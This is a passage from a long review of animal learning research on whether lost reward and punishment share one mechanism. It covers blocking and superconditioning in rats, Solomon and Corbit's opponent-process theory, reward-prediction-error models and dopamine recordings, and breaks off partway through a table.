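In *Motivational state controls the prediction error in Pavlovian appetitive-aversive interactions*, Laurent, Balleine and Westbrook (2018) found that a signal for no food blocked learning about a new signal when foot shock followed both. This more recent result replicates one part of Dickinson and Dearing's findings. The blocking is probably real, but the earlier failures to find it suggest that it is easy to miss.

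### Food signals and stronger fear

The same theory predicts that a signal for food will make a shock more surprising and increase fear of a new signal. *An appetitive conditioned stimulus enhances fear acquisition and impairs fear extinction* tested this with two groups of eight rats. All the rats got sugar water during one light and none during another. One group was then given the sugar light and a new tone together with a shock, four times. The other group got the same training with the no-sugar light.

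When the experimenters played the tone alone, the group that had heard it with the sugar light froze more. The difference was clearly significant, but it has two possible explanations. The sugar light may have increased fear of the tone in that group. Alternatively, the other light may have become a signal for no sugar, because sugar was common in the box but never came during that light, and this could have blocked fear of the tone in the comparison group. The experimenters acknowledge that either effect, or both, could have produced the result. Dickinson's 1977 experiment left a similar doubt, because his signal for food increased fear compared with a stimulus presented at random but not compared with one presented without food.

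Superconditioning may also be a misleading name. In the calculation above, the new signal reaches −0.9 beside a signal for food and −0.5 beside a neutral stimulus, but it would eventually reach −1 if it were the only signal before the shock. A signal for food may only prevent the new signal from losing part of the learning to the stimulus beside it. This could explain why Navarro and colleagues found in 1989 that a signal trained beside a safety signal was no more frightening than one trained by itself.

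Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on how rats lose fear. The experimenters paired a tone with shock for all the rats, then played it 24 times without shock. During these trials, one group saw a light that signaled sugar along with the tone, and the other saw a light that did not signal sugar. The sugar light reduced freezing while it was on. But when the tone later came on alone, the rats that had seen the sugar light froze far more than the others. The expected sugar seems to have cancelled the expected shock, so when neither came, the rats had no prediction error to learn from.

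This result is also evidence against an explanation based on attention. If the sugar light had simply distracted rats from the tone, it should have weakened learning in both experiments, but the rats with the sugar light learned more about the tone when shocks came and lost less of their fear when the shocks stopped.

### A signal that comes after shock

Laurent, Westbrook and Balleine examined the opposite arrangement in *Affective Valence Regulates Associative Competition in Pavlovian Conditioning* (2022), testing whether a signal for safety would block learning about food. In their first experiment, eight hungry rats had two training sessions a day for six days. In one session, a 20-second stimulus ended with a shock. In the other, a different stimulus came on five seconds after each shock.

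The rats froze much more during the stimulus that came before the shock (F(1, 7) = 107.24, p < 0.001). F compares the size of a difference with the variation among the animals, so a larger value is stronger evidence of a real effect. The rats froze less during the stimulus that came after the shock than they had just before the shock (F(1, 7) = 7.89, p < 0.05), which suggests that this stimulus had become an inhibitor.

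Over the next two days of training, the experimenters presented each of these stimuli eight times with a new stimulus, followed by a food pellet. They then presented the new stimuli alone and counted visits to the food cup. The rats visited the cup more often during the new stimulus that had accompanied the shock signal. But this experiment could not show whether the shock signal had increased learning about food or the safety signal had reduced it.

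A second experiment distinguished between these possibilities with two groups of eight rats. One group had a stimulus that came before shock, and the other had one that came after it. Both groups also had a control stimulus that came without shock. Each of a rat's two stimuli then appeared with its own new stimulus before food, as in the first experiment.

| Experiment | Companions compared | New stimulus with more visits to the cup | Test |
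|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shock signal and safety signal | The one trained with the shock signal | F(1, 7) = 21.90, p < 0.01 |
| 2, shock-signal group | Shock signal and control | The one trained with the shock signal | F(1, 7) = 12.24, p < 0.05 |
| 2, safety-signal group | Safety signal and control | The one trained with the control | F(1, 7) = 15.64, p < 0.01 |

The two groups in the second experiment also differed significantly (F(1, 14) = 26.80, p < 0.001). The shock signal increased learning about food, and the safety signal blocked it. The results show that the increase came from the shock signal, although one passage in the paper's discussion attributes it to the safety signal.

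The evidence for the increase is better than the evidence for blocking, because the control stimulus was not entirely neutral. In the safety-signal group, rats froze more during the control than when no stimulus was present (F(1, 7) = 14.99, p < 0.01). If they were slightly afraid of it, food would have surprised them more after the control, and they would have learned more about the stimulus presented with it. That extra learning could account for some of the apparent blocking. The rats in the shock-signal group also froze during the control, but in their case extra learning would have made the increase look smaller than it was.

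The safety signal is also less well established in the second experiment. The rats froze about as much during it as they did before the shock, and the experimenters did not test whether it suppressed fear of another signal. More importantly, the signal came just after a shock had ended, so the rats may have linked it with relief instead of learning that an expected shock would not come. A signal for no food, by contrast, predicts that expected food will not come. The experiment is therefore only an approximate counterpart to those in which a signal for no food blocked fear.

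Even so, the result is a problem for Krank's revision of the two-system theory, in which a safety signal can cancel fear but cannot add to appetite. Krank could reply that the rats were still afraid of the box, and that the safety signal removed some of that fear and raised their expectation of food, making the food less surprising. To prevent this, the experimenters gave the rats free food in the box before and after the shock training. They also point out that in the first experiment the same rats met both signals in the same box, so fear of the box should have affected both alike. This is a good argument against explaining the whole result by fear of the box, but it does not rule out Krank's reply, because only the safety signal would have removed the fear.

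### What happens to the old signal?

The blocking experiments measure what a rat learns about a new signal, but the shock also changes the old signal. Goodman and Fowler describe 1982 findings by DeVito and Fowler that a signal for food became a signal for shock faster than a new stimulus did, while a signal for no food did so more slowly. This looks like the opposite of what the equivalence predicts, since a signal that is already bad should need little further training to become frightening.

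Goodman and Fowler argue that surprise explains both results. A shock is more surprising after a signal for food, and when no other signal is present, the food signal receives all of the extra learning. But this explanation cannot work if food and shock share a single scale. With a learning rate of 0.5, one shock takes a signal for food from 0.8 to −0.1, a new signal from 0 to −0.5, and a signal for no food from −0.8 to −0.9. The food signal changes most but is still the least frightening, because it started furthest from the value of shock.

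Separate stores for reward and punishment can explain the finding if surprise depends on both. The same errors would raise the punisher value to 0.9 for the food signal, 0.5 for the new signal and 0.1 for the signal for no food. A response that depended only on the punisher value would then appear soonest to the food signal. This is one of the few cases where the two accounts predict different results. However, attention could produce the same order, since Dickinson found in 1976 that rats keep attending to a tone that has been paired with food.

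Rats also learn different amounts about a food signal and a neutral signal that come before the same shock. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives all signals on a trial the same error, so both should change by the same amount. But *An appetitive conditioned stimulus enhances fear acquisition and impairs fear extinction* reports that a signal for sugar gained more fear than an equally familiar neutral stimulus. To compare the two, the experimenters tested each together with another stimulus, chosen to balance their different histories with sugar. How much a signal changes seems to depend partly on its own prediction error, as well as on the total prediction.

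### Does hunger change the error?

A rat that has eaten its fill has less use for food. But if a food signal kept the value it gained in training, being full would not change what the rat learned from a shock. A shock after a food signal worth 0.8 would produce an error of −1.8 whether the rat was hungry or not.

Laurent and colleagues found that a signal for food increased rats' fear of a new signal less after the rats went from hungry to sated. In the numerical example, if satiety reduces the food signal's value from 0.8 to 0.2, the error falls from −1.8 to −1.2. The new signal then ends at −0.6 instead of −0.9, close to the −0.5 it would reach beside a neutral stimulus. Rats appear to compare the shock with the food's current value to them.

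By the same reasoning, a signal for no food should lose most of its power to block fear in a sated rat. If the signal's value shrank from −0.8 to −0.2, the error would grow from −0.2 to −0.8, and the rat would learn almost as much as usual about the new signal. This is still a prediction, because the satiety experiment tested the signal for food. It would fit the finding that sated rats show no sign of disappointment when given weaker sucrose. A signal for shock should block fear whether or not the rat has eaten, so a signal for no food could replace it only while the rat wanted the food.

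The 2022 paper treats the effect of satiety as some evidence that animals have more than two motivational systems. Hunger, thirst, pain and illness might each have their own system, and interactions among these might make it look as if there were one general system for reward and another for punishment. But a single scale could also produce this effect if hunger adjusted the value of food before the animal added up its predictions.

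Competition between food and water is harder for a single scale to explain. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports that signals for nutrients compete more strongly with other signals for nutrients than with signals for fluids, depending on what the animal lacks. If each signal contributed only a number to a common total, two signals with the same number would compete equally well whether they predicted food or water. This result also complicates the blocking that Ganesan and Pearce found. Their rats were both hungry and thirsty, so food and water may have been interchangeable partly because the rats needed both.

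### Why might a rat learn from the signal but not act on it?

A signal for shock also affects behavior an animal has already learned. If a rat has learned to avoid shock by running between two compartments, a separately trained signal for shock makes it run more. Another test of whether a signal for no food can take the place of a signal for shock is therefore whether it also makes the rat run more.

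Campese, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Motivational Factors Underlying Aversive Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, found that a signal for no food could not take the place of a signal for shock. It did not make the animals run more, but a signal for a klaxon did. The klaxon result shows that the signal does not have to predict the outcome the animal is trying to avoid. *Pavlovian Extinction and Recovery Effects in Aversive Pavlovian to Instrumental Transfer* also reports that a klaxon signal has this effect, and suggests that it works through general motivation, whereas a signal for shock may also work by bringing the shock to mind. If a signal for no food activated the same general aversive system as a klaxon signal, it should have made the animals run more too.

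The signal's failure to increase running is not decisive, because fox urine and a tone that came before it did not increase running either. Rodents have good reason to avoid a predator, so the test may miss some things they find unpleasant. The smell may also have been too weak, or it may have favoured another defence, such as keeping still. A signal for no food could therefore be unpleasant without increasing running.

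The signal may also have been too weak. Goodman and Fowler found no reliable blocking with the milder shock and only a modest effect with the stronger one. A signal with a small negative value could make a shock slightly less surprising over many trials but still be too weak to make an animal run. In that case the signals for no food and for shock would differ in strength, and a signal for the loss of a much larger or more valuable reward might increase avoidance.

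A more interesting possibility is that learning and action use different information. A signal can block fear just by making the shock less of a change for the worse, but to increase avoidance it has to strengthen a defence against danger. Someone who has just lost a large sum of money may be less upset by a parking fine, but the loss gives them no reason to flee the building. Lost food and shock could share a negative value in the calculation of prediction errors and still prepare a rat to do different things.

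Signals for lost food can prompt action. In the hurdle experiments, rats learned to jump away from a lamp that had come on when their food cup was empty. This was a new response, and it removed the signal. In the avoidance test, the signal instead had to strengthen a response that the animals had already learned for another reason. Frustration may not do this, even if it is unpleasant.

Experimenters could find out by giving both tests to the same hungry rats. They would first check that a signal for no food blocks fear of a new stimulus, then see whether it increases avoidance of shock. They would also need a signal for a klaxon that blocked fear equally well. If only the klaxon signal then made the rats run more, a difference in the signals' strength could not easily explain the result. Lost food and shock would be interchangeable in value, but only the signal for a threat would make the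 rat defensive.

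## Is relief the mirror image of frustration?

The safety signal that blocked learning about food may have worked through relief, either that a shock had ended or that an expected shock had not come. Distress over a reward can also arise in two ways, when an expected reward fails to arrive or when a reward arrives and then stops. Amsel's theory of frustration deals with the first case. In the 1970s Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed a theory of what happens when an event stops.

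### A fast reaction and a slow opposite

Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, argued that most events that arouse strong feelings set off two reactions in the brain. The first, which they called the a process, starts at once and lasts as long as the event. It triggers a b process with the opposite emotional quality, which starts later, builds up slowly and takes time to die away. The animal's emotional state is the difference between the two. They took the idea from theories of colour vision. Someone who looks at a red light for half a minute sees the red fade, and then sees a green after-image when the light goes off.

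The a process hardly changes with experience, but after many repetitions the b process starts sooner, becomes larger and lasts longer. It weakens with disuse. The table uses invented numbers to show what the theory predicts for a first shock and a hundredth shock.

| Moment | First shock: a, b | Feeling | Hundredth shock: a, b | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the shock begins | 10, 0 | 10 unpleasant | 10, 4 | 6 unpleasant |
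| Just before it ends | 10, 3 | 7 unpleasant | 10, 9 | 1 unpleasant |
| Just after it ends | 0, 3 | 3 pleasant | 0, 9 | 9 pleasant |
| A minute later | 0, 0 | Neutral | 0, 5 | 5 pleasant |

The hundredth shock is less unpleasant than the first because a stronger b process opposes it, and that process also makes the relief afterward greater. Repeating a pleasant event reduces the pleasure and makes the end of the event more distressing. Solomon and Corbit used this to explain drug addiction. In their account, each dose removes the craving left by the last one but also strengthens the process that causes craving.

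A simpler explanation is that relief comes from contrast, in which the end of a shock feels good compared with the shock. If so, relief should be greatest after the first shocks, which are the most distressing. Solomon and Corbit's theory instead predicts the most relief after later shocks, when the shocks have become easier to bear.

### Shocked dogs and parachutists

Some of their evidence came from dogs that received ten-second shocks in a harness. During the first few shocks the dogs screeched and thrashed, and when the experimenters released them they moved slowly and seemed hesitant and unfriendly. After days of this, the dogs only whined during shocks. When released, they rushed around, wagged their tails and jumped up at people, in what the experimenters called "a fit of joy".

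Heart rates changed in a similar way. The first shocks raised some dogs' heart rates by 150 beats a minute. When the shock ended, the rate often dropped to 20 or 30 beats below normal, then recovered within a minute. After several sessions the shock hardly raised the heart rate at all, but afterwards the rate sometimes fell more than 50 beats below normal and took two to five minutes to recover.

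Solomon and Corbit also cited a study of parachutists. Beginners were often terrified during the jump and looked stunned when they landed. Experienced jumpers were tense or eager beforehand and exhilarated afterwards, sometimes for hours.

The heart recordings are good evidence of a rebound that grows with repetition, but a slow heart rate is not necessarily a sign of pleasure. The dogs' behaviour looks more like pleasure, but another possible explanation is that they had learned that release meant no more shocks that day, since the experimenters released them at the end of every session. The parachutists who stayed terrified may have given up jumping before they became experienced.

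The theory is also hard to refute, because Solomon and Corbit allowed that some feelings have no b process and admitted that they could not tell in advance which ones. They suggested nausea and the mild pleasure of marijuana as examples.

### Ending a reward and omitting one

Unlike Amsel's frustration, Solomon and Corbit's after-reaction requires no expectation, only that the event has happened. A rat that has just finished a food pellet may be distressed because the pleasure has ended. This can't explain the distress of a rat that finds an empty cup, because that rat had no food to enjoy.

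Signals complicate this distinction. Solomon and Corbit thought that a signal for food could come to arouse a weaker form of the a process. If a tone makes a rat feel good, the end of the tone should leave it feeling bad, and the rat's distress at the empty cup would then be an after-effect of pleasant anticipation. To separate the theories, an experimenter therefore has to give an animal a reward it has never had before and then take it away. Solomon and Corbit's theory predicts distress, whereas Amsel's predicts it only if the animal has already come to expect more.

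Solomon (1980), in *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, describes taking a bottle away from babies about 12 hours old, who are not usually hungry. He and a colleague woke the sleeping babies by putting the teat in their mouths, let them suck for a minute and then removed it. The babies started crying within ten seconds, cried for several minutes and went back to sleep. Solomon calls the experiment brief and incomplete. He does not mention a comparison with babies who were woken without getting a bottle, so the experiment does not show that losing the milk caused the crying.

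Newly hatched ducklings provide better evidence. They become attached to a moving object as they would to their mother, and make high-pitched distress calls when it disappears. In 1978 Starr, working in Solomon's laboratory, showed four groups of ducklings such an object for a total of six minutes each. After each removal, he measured how much of the first minute they spent calling.

| How the ducklings saw the object | Distress calling |
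|---|---|
| Twelve times for 30 seconds, 1 minute apart | Grew to about three-quarters of the minute |
| Twelve times for 30 seconds, 2 minutes apart | Grew less |
| Twelve times for 30 seconds, 5 minutes apart | Did not grow |
| Once for 6 minutes | About three-quarters of the minute at the first removal |

The theory explains these results if the b process strengthens while the object is present and weakens while it is away, returning to its original strength within five minutes. Solomon (1980), in *Recent Experiments Testing an Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, considered whether the ducklings had instead learned that the object's arrival meant it would soon leave, or that calling brought it back. But the ducklings that saw the object once for six minutes could not have learned either, because it had never left before.

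This is a convincing argument against those two explanations, but it does not rule out a simpler kind of expectation. A duckling that has watched an object for six minutes may expect it to stay, and a baby that has been sucking for a minute may expect more milk.

Solomon also looked for distress after food that had arrived as expected. Hungry rats that get a tiny pellet every minute or two start drinking between pellets, and can drink five to ten times as much as they normally would with their food. They drink mostly soon after a pellet, and more with sweet pellets than with bitter ones. The habit did not develop when pellets came more than about 200 seconds apart. Solomon suggested that each pellet leaves a brief craving, which drinking relieves. Pigeons became more restless after nine seconds of access to food than after one and a half.

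Amsel's theory does not predict frustration from a pellet that arrives on time, but the period without food that follows could be frustrating. In *Can surprising nonreward and adjunctive behavior influence each other?*, Rick, Donaire and colleagues (2018) list frustration over such periods among the existing explanations of this drinking. The evidence from drinking therefore does not distinguish between the two theories.

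A comparable test of relief looks for an after-reaction to shock when the animal has no reason to feel safe. In *An opponent-process interpretation of postshock bursts in appetitive responding*, LaBarbera and Caul (1976) trained eight hungry rats to press a lever for food. Four times an hour, a warning signal came on and ended in a half-second shock. On three of the four trials, another shock came just before the signal. The rats pressed more during the signal on those trials than on the fourth, and most when the earlier shock was strongest.

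Another shock always followed the first, so the first did not mean the rats were safe. Relief when the first shock ended could have offset some of their fear of the signal, as the theory predicts. But the shock might also have distracted them from the signal, which would increase pressing even without relief. The test Solomon wanted, with some shocks close together and others far apart, would help distinguish these explanations, because only a process that grows with use should depend on the spacing in the way Starr found.

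### Rebound from a depleted channel

A rebound can happen without a second process that builds up. Stephen Grossberg, who develops mathematical models of the brain, proposed a circuit called a gated dipole. *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002) says that the slow change in Grossberg's account takes place in the system that responds to the event, not in its opponent.

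The dipole has two competing channels, for example one for reward and one for its opposite. Both receive the same steady background signal, called arousal, and a reward adds to the signal in the reward channel. Each channel's output is its signal multiplied by its remaining supply of a chemical transmitter (the "gate"), which runs down with use and recovers slowly. In this example, arousal contributes a signal of 1, a reward adds another 1, and a channel's transmitter settles at 1 ÷ (1 + signal).

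| Moment | Reward channel | Opposite channel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 1 × 0.50 = 0.50 | 1 × 0.50 = 0.50 | 0 |
| The reward begins | 2 × 0.50 = 1.00 | 1 × 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The reward continues | 2 × 0.33 = 0.67 | 1 × 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.17 |
| The reward ends | 1 × 0.33 = 0.33 | 1 × 0.50 = 0.50 | −0.17 |

The pleasure peaks, fades to a steady level and then gives way to displeasure, which lasts until the reward channel's transmitter has recovered. The opposite channel never changes, and dominates only because the reward channel is depleted.

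The two mechanisms predict different effects from a drug that blocks the opposing side. In Solomon and Corbit's theory, the drug would restore a pleasure that had faded with repetition to full strength, whereas in the dipole the pleasure would still fade because the reward channel would still run low on transmitter.

Grossberg also used the dipole to explain distress at an omitted reward. A surprise increases arousal in both channels, which raises output more in the channel with more transmitter. For example, a signal for food may keep the reward channel active and partly deplete its transmitter, as in the third row. If the food then fails to arrive and the surprise adds 2 to both signals, the reward channel's output becomes 4 × 0.33 = 1.33 and the opposite channel's becomes 3 × 0.50 = 1.50. The balance turns negative even though the food signal is still on. In this account, the end of a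 reward and the omission of one start the rebound differently but use the same circuit.

### Subtracting the average reward

Daw and colleagues derived a similar rebound from a theory of learning. They started with temporal-difference learning, a method from computer science that resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule but updates its predictions from moment to moment. In the usual version, the prediction is the total reward expected during the rest of a trial. But an animal's life is not divided into trials, and a total with no end could grow forever. Daw and colleagues therefore measured each reward against the long-run average:

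error = reward − average reward + change in prediction

new average = rate × reward + (1 − rate) × old average

The change in prediction is the future reward the animal expects now minus what it expected a moment ago. If nothing signals the rewards, this term stays near zero and the error depends on the first two terms. The table assumes a rate of 0.2 and an animal that gets a reward of 1 at each of ten moments and then nothing.

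| Moment | Average reward | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1st reward | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5th reward | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10th reward | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 1st moment without reward | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5th moment without reward | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| 10th moment without reward | 0.10 | −0.10 |

If the animal feels this error as pleasure or displeasure, which Daw and colleagues call a crude assumption, its pleasure is greatest when the rewards start and its displeasure just after they stop. The average acts like the b process because it builds up slowly, outlasts the rewards and is subtracted from them. It is also an expectation of how much reward the world provides. On this account, Amsel and Solomon were describing the same thing, because an animal gets less than it expected both when a reward ends and when one is omitted.

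Starr's ducklings fit this account fairly well. Suppose the object counts as a reward of 1 while it is present, and the average moves about 63% of the way to a new level in two minutes. When the object is first removed, after 30 seconds, the average is 0.22. By the twelfth removal it has risen to 0.42 with one-minute gaps, 0.31 with two-minute gaps and only 0.24 with five-minute gaps, which is the order Starr found. The ducklings could therefore have been responding to a simple expectation, so the experiment does not show that the after-reaction can occur without one.

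The running average does not fit all the results. For ducklings that spent six minutes with the object, the average would be 0.95, more than twice the highest value for the other groups, yet they called no more than the group with one-minute gaps. They may have been calling as much as they could. A more serious problem is that ducklings kept away from the object for several days, until they had stopped calling, later became distressed again after fewer exposures than it had taken the first time. If their distress depended only on a running average that had returned to zero, it should have taken just as many exposures to return.

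A single average also cannot explain both a craving for peanuts that lasts minutes and grief that lasts months. Daw and colleagues suggest that the average should change as fast as the animal expects the world to change. They acknowledge that real animals probably track rewards over several timescales at once, and that nobody knew how to combine those timescales.

### Putting omitted reward in the aversive channel

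To include punishers, Daw and colleagues treated them as negative rewards:

error = reward − average reward − punisher + average punisher + change in prediction

The average punisher has a plus sign, so a long series of shocks produces relief when it stops, just as a long series of rewards produces distress. The model then divides this error between two channels. Nerve cells cannot fire at a negative rate, so a single group of cells would have difficulty reporting large errors in both directions. The fast part of the error leaves out the two averages. If P is the size of a positive fast error and N is the size of a negative one, the channels are:

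appetitive channel = α × P − (1 − α) × N + average punisher

aversive channel = α × N − (1 − α) × P + average reward

The number α determines how far the channels specialise. With α = 1, the fast error affects only one channel at a time. Daw and colleagues also used α = 0.8, so that an outcome worse than expected slightly suppresses the appetitive channel as well as exciting the aversive one. The table uses α = 0.8 for events worth 1 and leaves out the averages.

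| Event | Fast error | Appetitive channel | Aversive channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected food | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Expected food does not come | −1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Unexpected shock | −1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected shock does not come | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

In the model, an omitted reward excites the aversive channel exactly as a shock does, and an omitted shock excites the appetitive channel exactly as food does. This is the strongest version of the equivalence between loss and punishment, but it follows from how the model is built. The model combines food and shock into one error, so each channel responds the same way whichever of them caused it.

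Daw and colleagues doubted that the brain is so symmetrical. They had to adjust the division by hand to match recordings from dopamine neurons, and admitted they had no compelling justification. They also suggested that each channel might store its own predictions. An animal in extinction could then learn a new negative prediction while keeping the old positive one, which would explain why Rescorla's rats kept some of their original learning.

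### What happened to the serotonin proposal?

Daw and colleagues identified the appetitive channel with dopamine and the aversive one with serotonin, two chemicals that nerve cells release widely in the brain. There was already good evidence that a brief burst of dopamine activity signals an error in predicting reward. The evidence that serotonin opposes dopamine was mostly indirect and came from drug studies. Increasing serotonin tended to reduce feeding and the pursuit of rewards, while increasing dopamine had the opposite effect.

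The model went well beyond this evidence. In it, slow changes in serotonin signal the average reward, slow changes in dopamine signal the average punisher, and brief bursts of serotonin signal errors in predicting punishment. Daw and colleagues described the last two proposals as more speculative. Recordings of single cells had given only a few hints of such serotonin bursts, and the usual chemical measurements were too slow to detect them.

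Eight years later, Dayan, one of the three, rejected the scheme. In *Opponency Revisited*, Boureau and Dayan (2010) call it "not tenable", partly because it covers only learned habits, ignoring built-in responses such as approaching food and freezing at a threat, and treats reward and punishment as more symmetrical than they are in nature. New experiments had also separated whether an outcome is good or bad from whether the animal has to act or hold back. The results cast doubt on the idea that the opposition between dopamine and serotonin is mainly about good and bad outcomes. Boureau and Dayan give more weight to a second contrast, between energising and inhibiting behaviour. They still think serotonin is involved in punishment, because punishers activate serotonin neurons.

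These assignments failed, but that does not refute the equations, which would produce the same rebound whichever chemicals carried the signals. Boureau and Dayan kept the average reward to explain how fast an animal should work. When rewards are frequent, an animal misses more of them by being idle, so it should work faster. This might also explain some of the vigour that Amsel attributed to frustration, because a rat's average reward would still be high just after its food stopped.

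### Learning from relief

If the end of a shock is pleasant, a stimulus that regularly comes just afterwards should become attractive. Moscovitch and LoLordo tested something close to this in 1968 with dogs that had learned to postpone shocks by repeating a response. The dogs normally responded about six times a minute, but a stimulus that had previously followed shocks cut this to about a fifth of that rate. They looked relaxed while the stimulus was on, although they still had reason to expect shocks in that place.

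Solomon and Corbit recognised that the dogs might only have been less afraid. They cited experiments by Weisman and Litner in which animals learned new responses that produced such a signal. The signal can therefore act as a reward, but it could be rewarding only because it reduces fear. As evidence of real pleasure, Solomon and Corbit wanted to see an animal work for the signal in a place it did not fear.

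An earlier experiment by Rescorla and LoLordo fits Solomon and Corbit's theory less well. It used a stimulus that signalled a period without shock but came on more than a minute after the last shock. The relief should have faded by then, yet the stimulus still made dogs respond less. To explain this, Solomon and Corbit had to assume that after hundreds of shocks the relief lasts for many minutes or even hours. That assumption is unnecessary if the dogs had learned that the stimulus meant no shock.

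In 1979, Overmier and his colleagues tested whether relief learning depends on earlier shocks. Their dogs received 300 shocks, and a stimulus followed either the first 40 or the last 40. A stimulus that had followed the last 40 later reduced the dogs' avoidance by about 40%, while one that had followed the first 40 slightly increased it. Solomon took this as strong support for his opponent-process theory, because the b process should be weak at first and strong after 260 shocks.

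The Rescorla-Wagner rule can also explain the difference. A stimulus becomes an inhibitor only if the animal expects a shock that does not come, and 260 shocks should have taught the dogs to expect one in that place. The dogs in the other group also received 260 more shocks after learning about the stimulus and before the test, which may have weakened what they had learned. Both theories therefore predict that a stimulus that follows shock will become more attractive as the number of shocks increases. This may be why the rabbits in Tait and Saladin's experiment licked less during a tone that had followed shocks, whereas other animals work to produce such signals.

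### Shocks that people expected but did not get

People can report whether relief is pleasant. Willems, Van Oudenhove and Vervliet (2025), in *Omissions of threat trigger subjective relief and prediction error-like signaling*, scanned the brains of 31 volunteers as they waited for electric shocks. Before each trial, a screen showed the probability of a shock (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%) and its strength (weak, moderate or strong), and a bar then counted down to the moment the shock was due. Most trials ended without a shock, and the volunteers rated how pleasant their relief was.

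Volunteers felt more relief when the missing shock would have been stronger and when it had been more likely. Strength mattered far more than probability, with effect sizes of 0.55 and 0.05. One reason may be that some volunteers stopped believing the stated probabilities, because shocks followed on a quarter of the trials whether the screen showed 25, 50 or 75%.

Willems and colleagues then tested whether activity in the part of the midbrain that contains most dopamine neurons behaved like a reward prediction error. They adapted three criteria that economists had developed for any such signal and applied them to missing shocks.

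| Criterion | Result in the midbrain |
|---|---|
| Larger response when the missing shock would have been stronger | Met (p < 0.005) |
| Larger response when the missing shock was more likely | Nearly met (p = 0.055) |
| Equal responses to a certain shock and a certain absence of shock | Not met: the certain shock produced a larger response (p < 0.001) |

On a strict reading, the signal is not a pure prediction error because it fails the third criterion. Willems and colleagues reply that the comparison is unfair, because a shock is striking even when a person expects it, and this region also responds to striking events. Their reply is reasonable, but the same sensitivity could weaken the rest of the evidence, because the absence of a strong, likely shock may be more striking than the absence of a weak, unlikely one.

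Midbrain activity was higher when participants rated their relief as more pleasant. Activity elsewhere in the brain looked less like a response to reward. The nucleus accumbens, a region closely linked with reward, did not respond to missing shocks, and activity fell in a part of the prefrontal cortex that is often more active during pleasure. A computer program trained to predict relief from activity across the whole brain made predictions that correlated only modestly with the ratings (r = 0.28), and leaving out the midbrain made little difference. This type of brain scan also cannot show whether the active cells were releasing dopamine.

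The ratings are better evidence than the scans that omission alone can cause relief, because they come from trials with no shock to recover from. But the volunteers had just spent several seconds dreading a shock, and in Solomon and Corbit's theory the end of dread is enough to produce relief. A stronger or more likely shock would cause more dread, so surprise and the end of dread predict the same ratings. Repetition might distinguish the two explanations, because a b process should strengthen with use. The volunteers' relief declined over the session, which fits surprise better if they were gradually learning that most shocks would not come. Alternatively, they may have come to dread the shocks less, or 24 delivered shocks may have been too few to strengthen the b process.

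### How far the symmetry goes

Relief and frustration are most alike in what causes them. Both can follow the end of an event or its omission, and both are stronger when the event is larger or more intense. Volunteers felt more relief when a strong shock was omitted than when a weak one was, just as Bower's rats ran faster after losing more pellets. Both should also fade if the shock or food repeatedly fails to come, because the animal stops expecting it.

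Relief and frustration are less alike in how they affect behavior. Solomon and Corbit pointed out that the distress after a pleasure drives an animal to seek the pleasure again, but the relief after a shock does not drive it to seek another shock. Relief only rewards whatever the animal has just done. They thought this was why people need some outside pressure, such as encouragement from friends, to make their first parachute jump but not to take a second peanut.

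The two states also differ in how they affect activity. Moscovitch and LoLordo's dogs relaxed and responded less, whereas a signal for food energises an animal, which suggests that relief is not simply a reward. The dogs that raced around after leaving the harness show that relief is not always calming, though they had also just regained their freedom. Frustration often makes rats more active, at least briefly. The equations of Daw and colleagues capture how good or bad an omission is, but not what the animal needs to do next. An animal whose food has not come may need to search, while one whose shock has not come can often rest.

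## Does the brain register lost reward and harm with the same signals?

Behavioural experiments have not settled whether losing a reward and being punished work through the same mechanism, so researchers have also studied the brain. They record from nerve cells when an animal misses an expected reward and when something unpleasant happens to it. For a fair comparison, the two events must be about equally bad for the animal. Suppose a cell almost stops firing when a monkey does not get a large drink it expected, but hardly changes its firing when a puff of air hits its cheek. The cell may respond only to missing rewards, or it may respond to anything bad and the monkey may not mind the puff.

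### Pricing a puff of air in juice

Fiorillo, Song and Yun (2013), in *Multiphasic Temporal Dynamics in Responses of Midbrain Dopamine Neurons*, measured how much juice two macaques would give up to avoid something unpleasant. A monkey chose between two pictures by looking at one. One picture always led to 180 microlitres of juice, a few drops, together with a puff of air. The other led to a varying amount of juice without the puff. If the monkey chose the pictures equally often when the second one offered 105 microlitres, the puff was worth 105 − 180 = −75 microlitres of juice.

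Earlier experimenters often assumed that an air puff was unpleasant if monkeys learned to blink before it came. But one monkey in this study would not give up any juice to avoid a puff near its eye that was at least ten times stronger than was needed to make it blink. It would not give up juice even to avoid a blast that pushed the loose skin of its cheek over the eye. The experimenters then aimed the air at the nostril, where blinking gave no protection. They adjusted the puff, a salty liquid and a bitter liquid until each had a value between −70 and −110 microlitres of juice. A loud sound had neither positive nor negative value for the monkeys, although the experimenter found it unpleasant.

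To test omission, Fiorillo and colleagues showed monkeys a picture that was followed by 240 microlitres of juice half of the time. The monkeys should have expected 120 microlitres on average, so getting none gave an error of 0 − 120 = −120. The researchers call this comparable to the other events, but they acknowledge that the calculation does not account for how much monkeys value different amounts. The 240 microlitres was also more than the 180 they had used to measure the puff's value.

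How bad the omission was compared with the puff could depend heavily on how the value of juice rises with its volume. If value rose with the square root of volume, for example, the omission would reduce it by 7.7 (half of √240) and the puff by 3.2 (√180 − √105). The omission would then be 2.4 times as bad as the puff, rather than the 1.6 times calculated from volume alone. During the choices, but not the recordings, the monkeys also knew when a puff was coming, and an unexpected puff may be worse.

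### Dopamine neurons and neutral sounds

The experimenters recorded from 195 cells in the midbrain that they identified as dopamine neurons by their slow electrical pulses and low firing rates. Loud or forceful events made many cells fire more within about a tenth of a second, whether or not the monkey disliked the events. Value had its clearest effect between 150 and 250 milliseconds after an event, when juice raised the firing rate and unpleasant events lowered it. The table shows how far the rate fell around then.

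| Event | Value in microlitres of juice | Neurons tested | Neurons clearly suppressed | Median firing rate, as a share of the rate beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted juice | About −120 | 88 | 51% | 61% |
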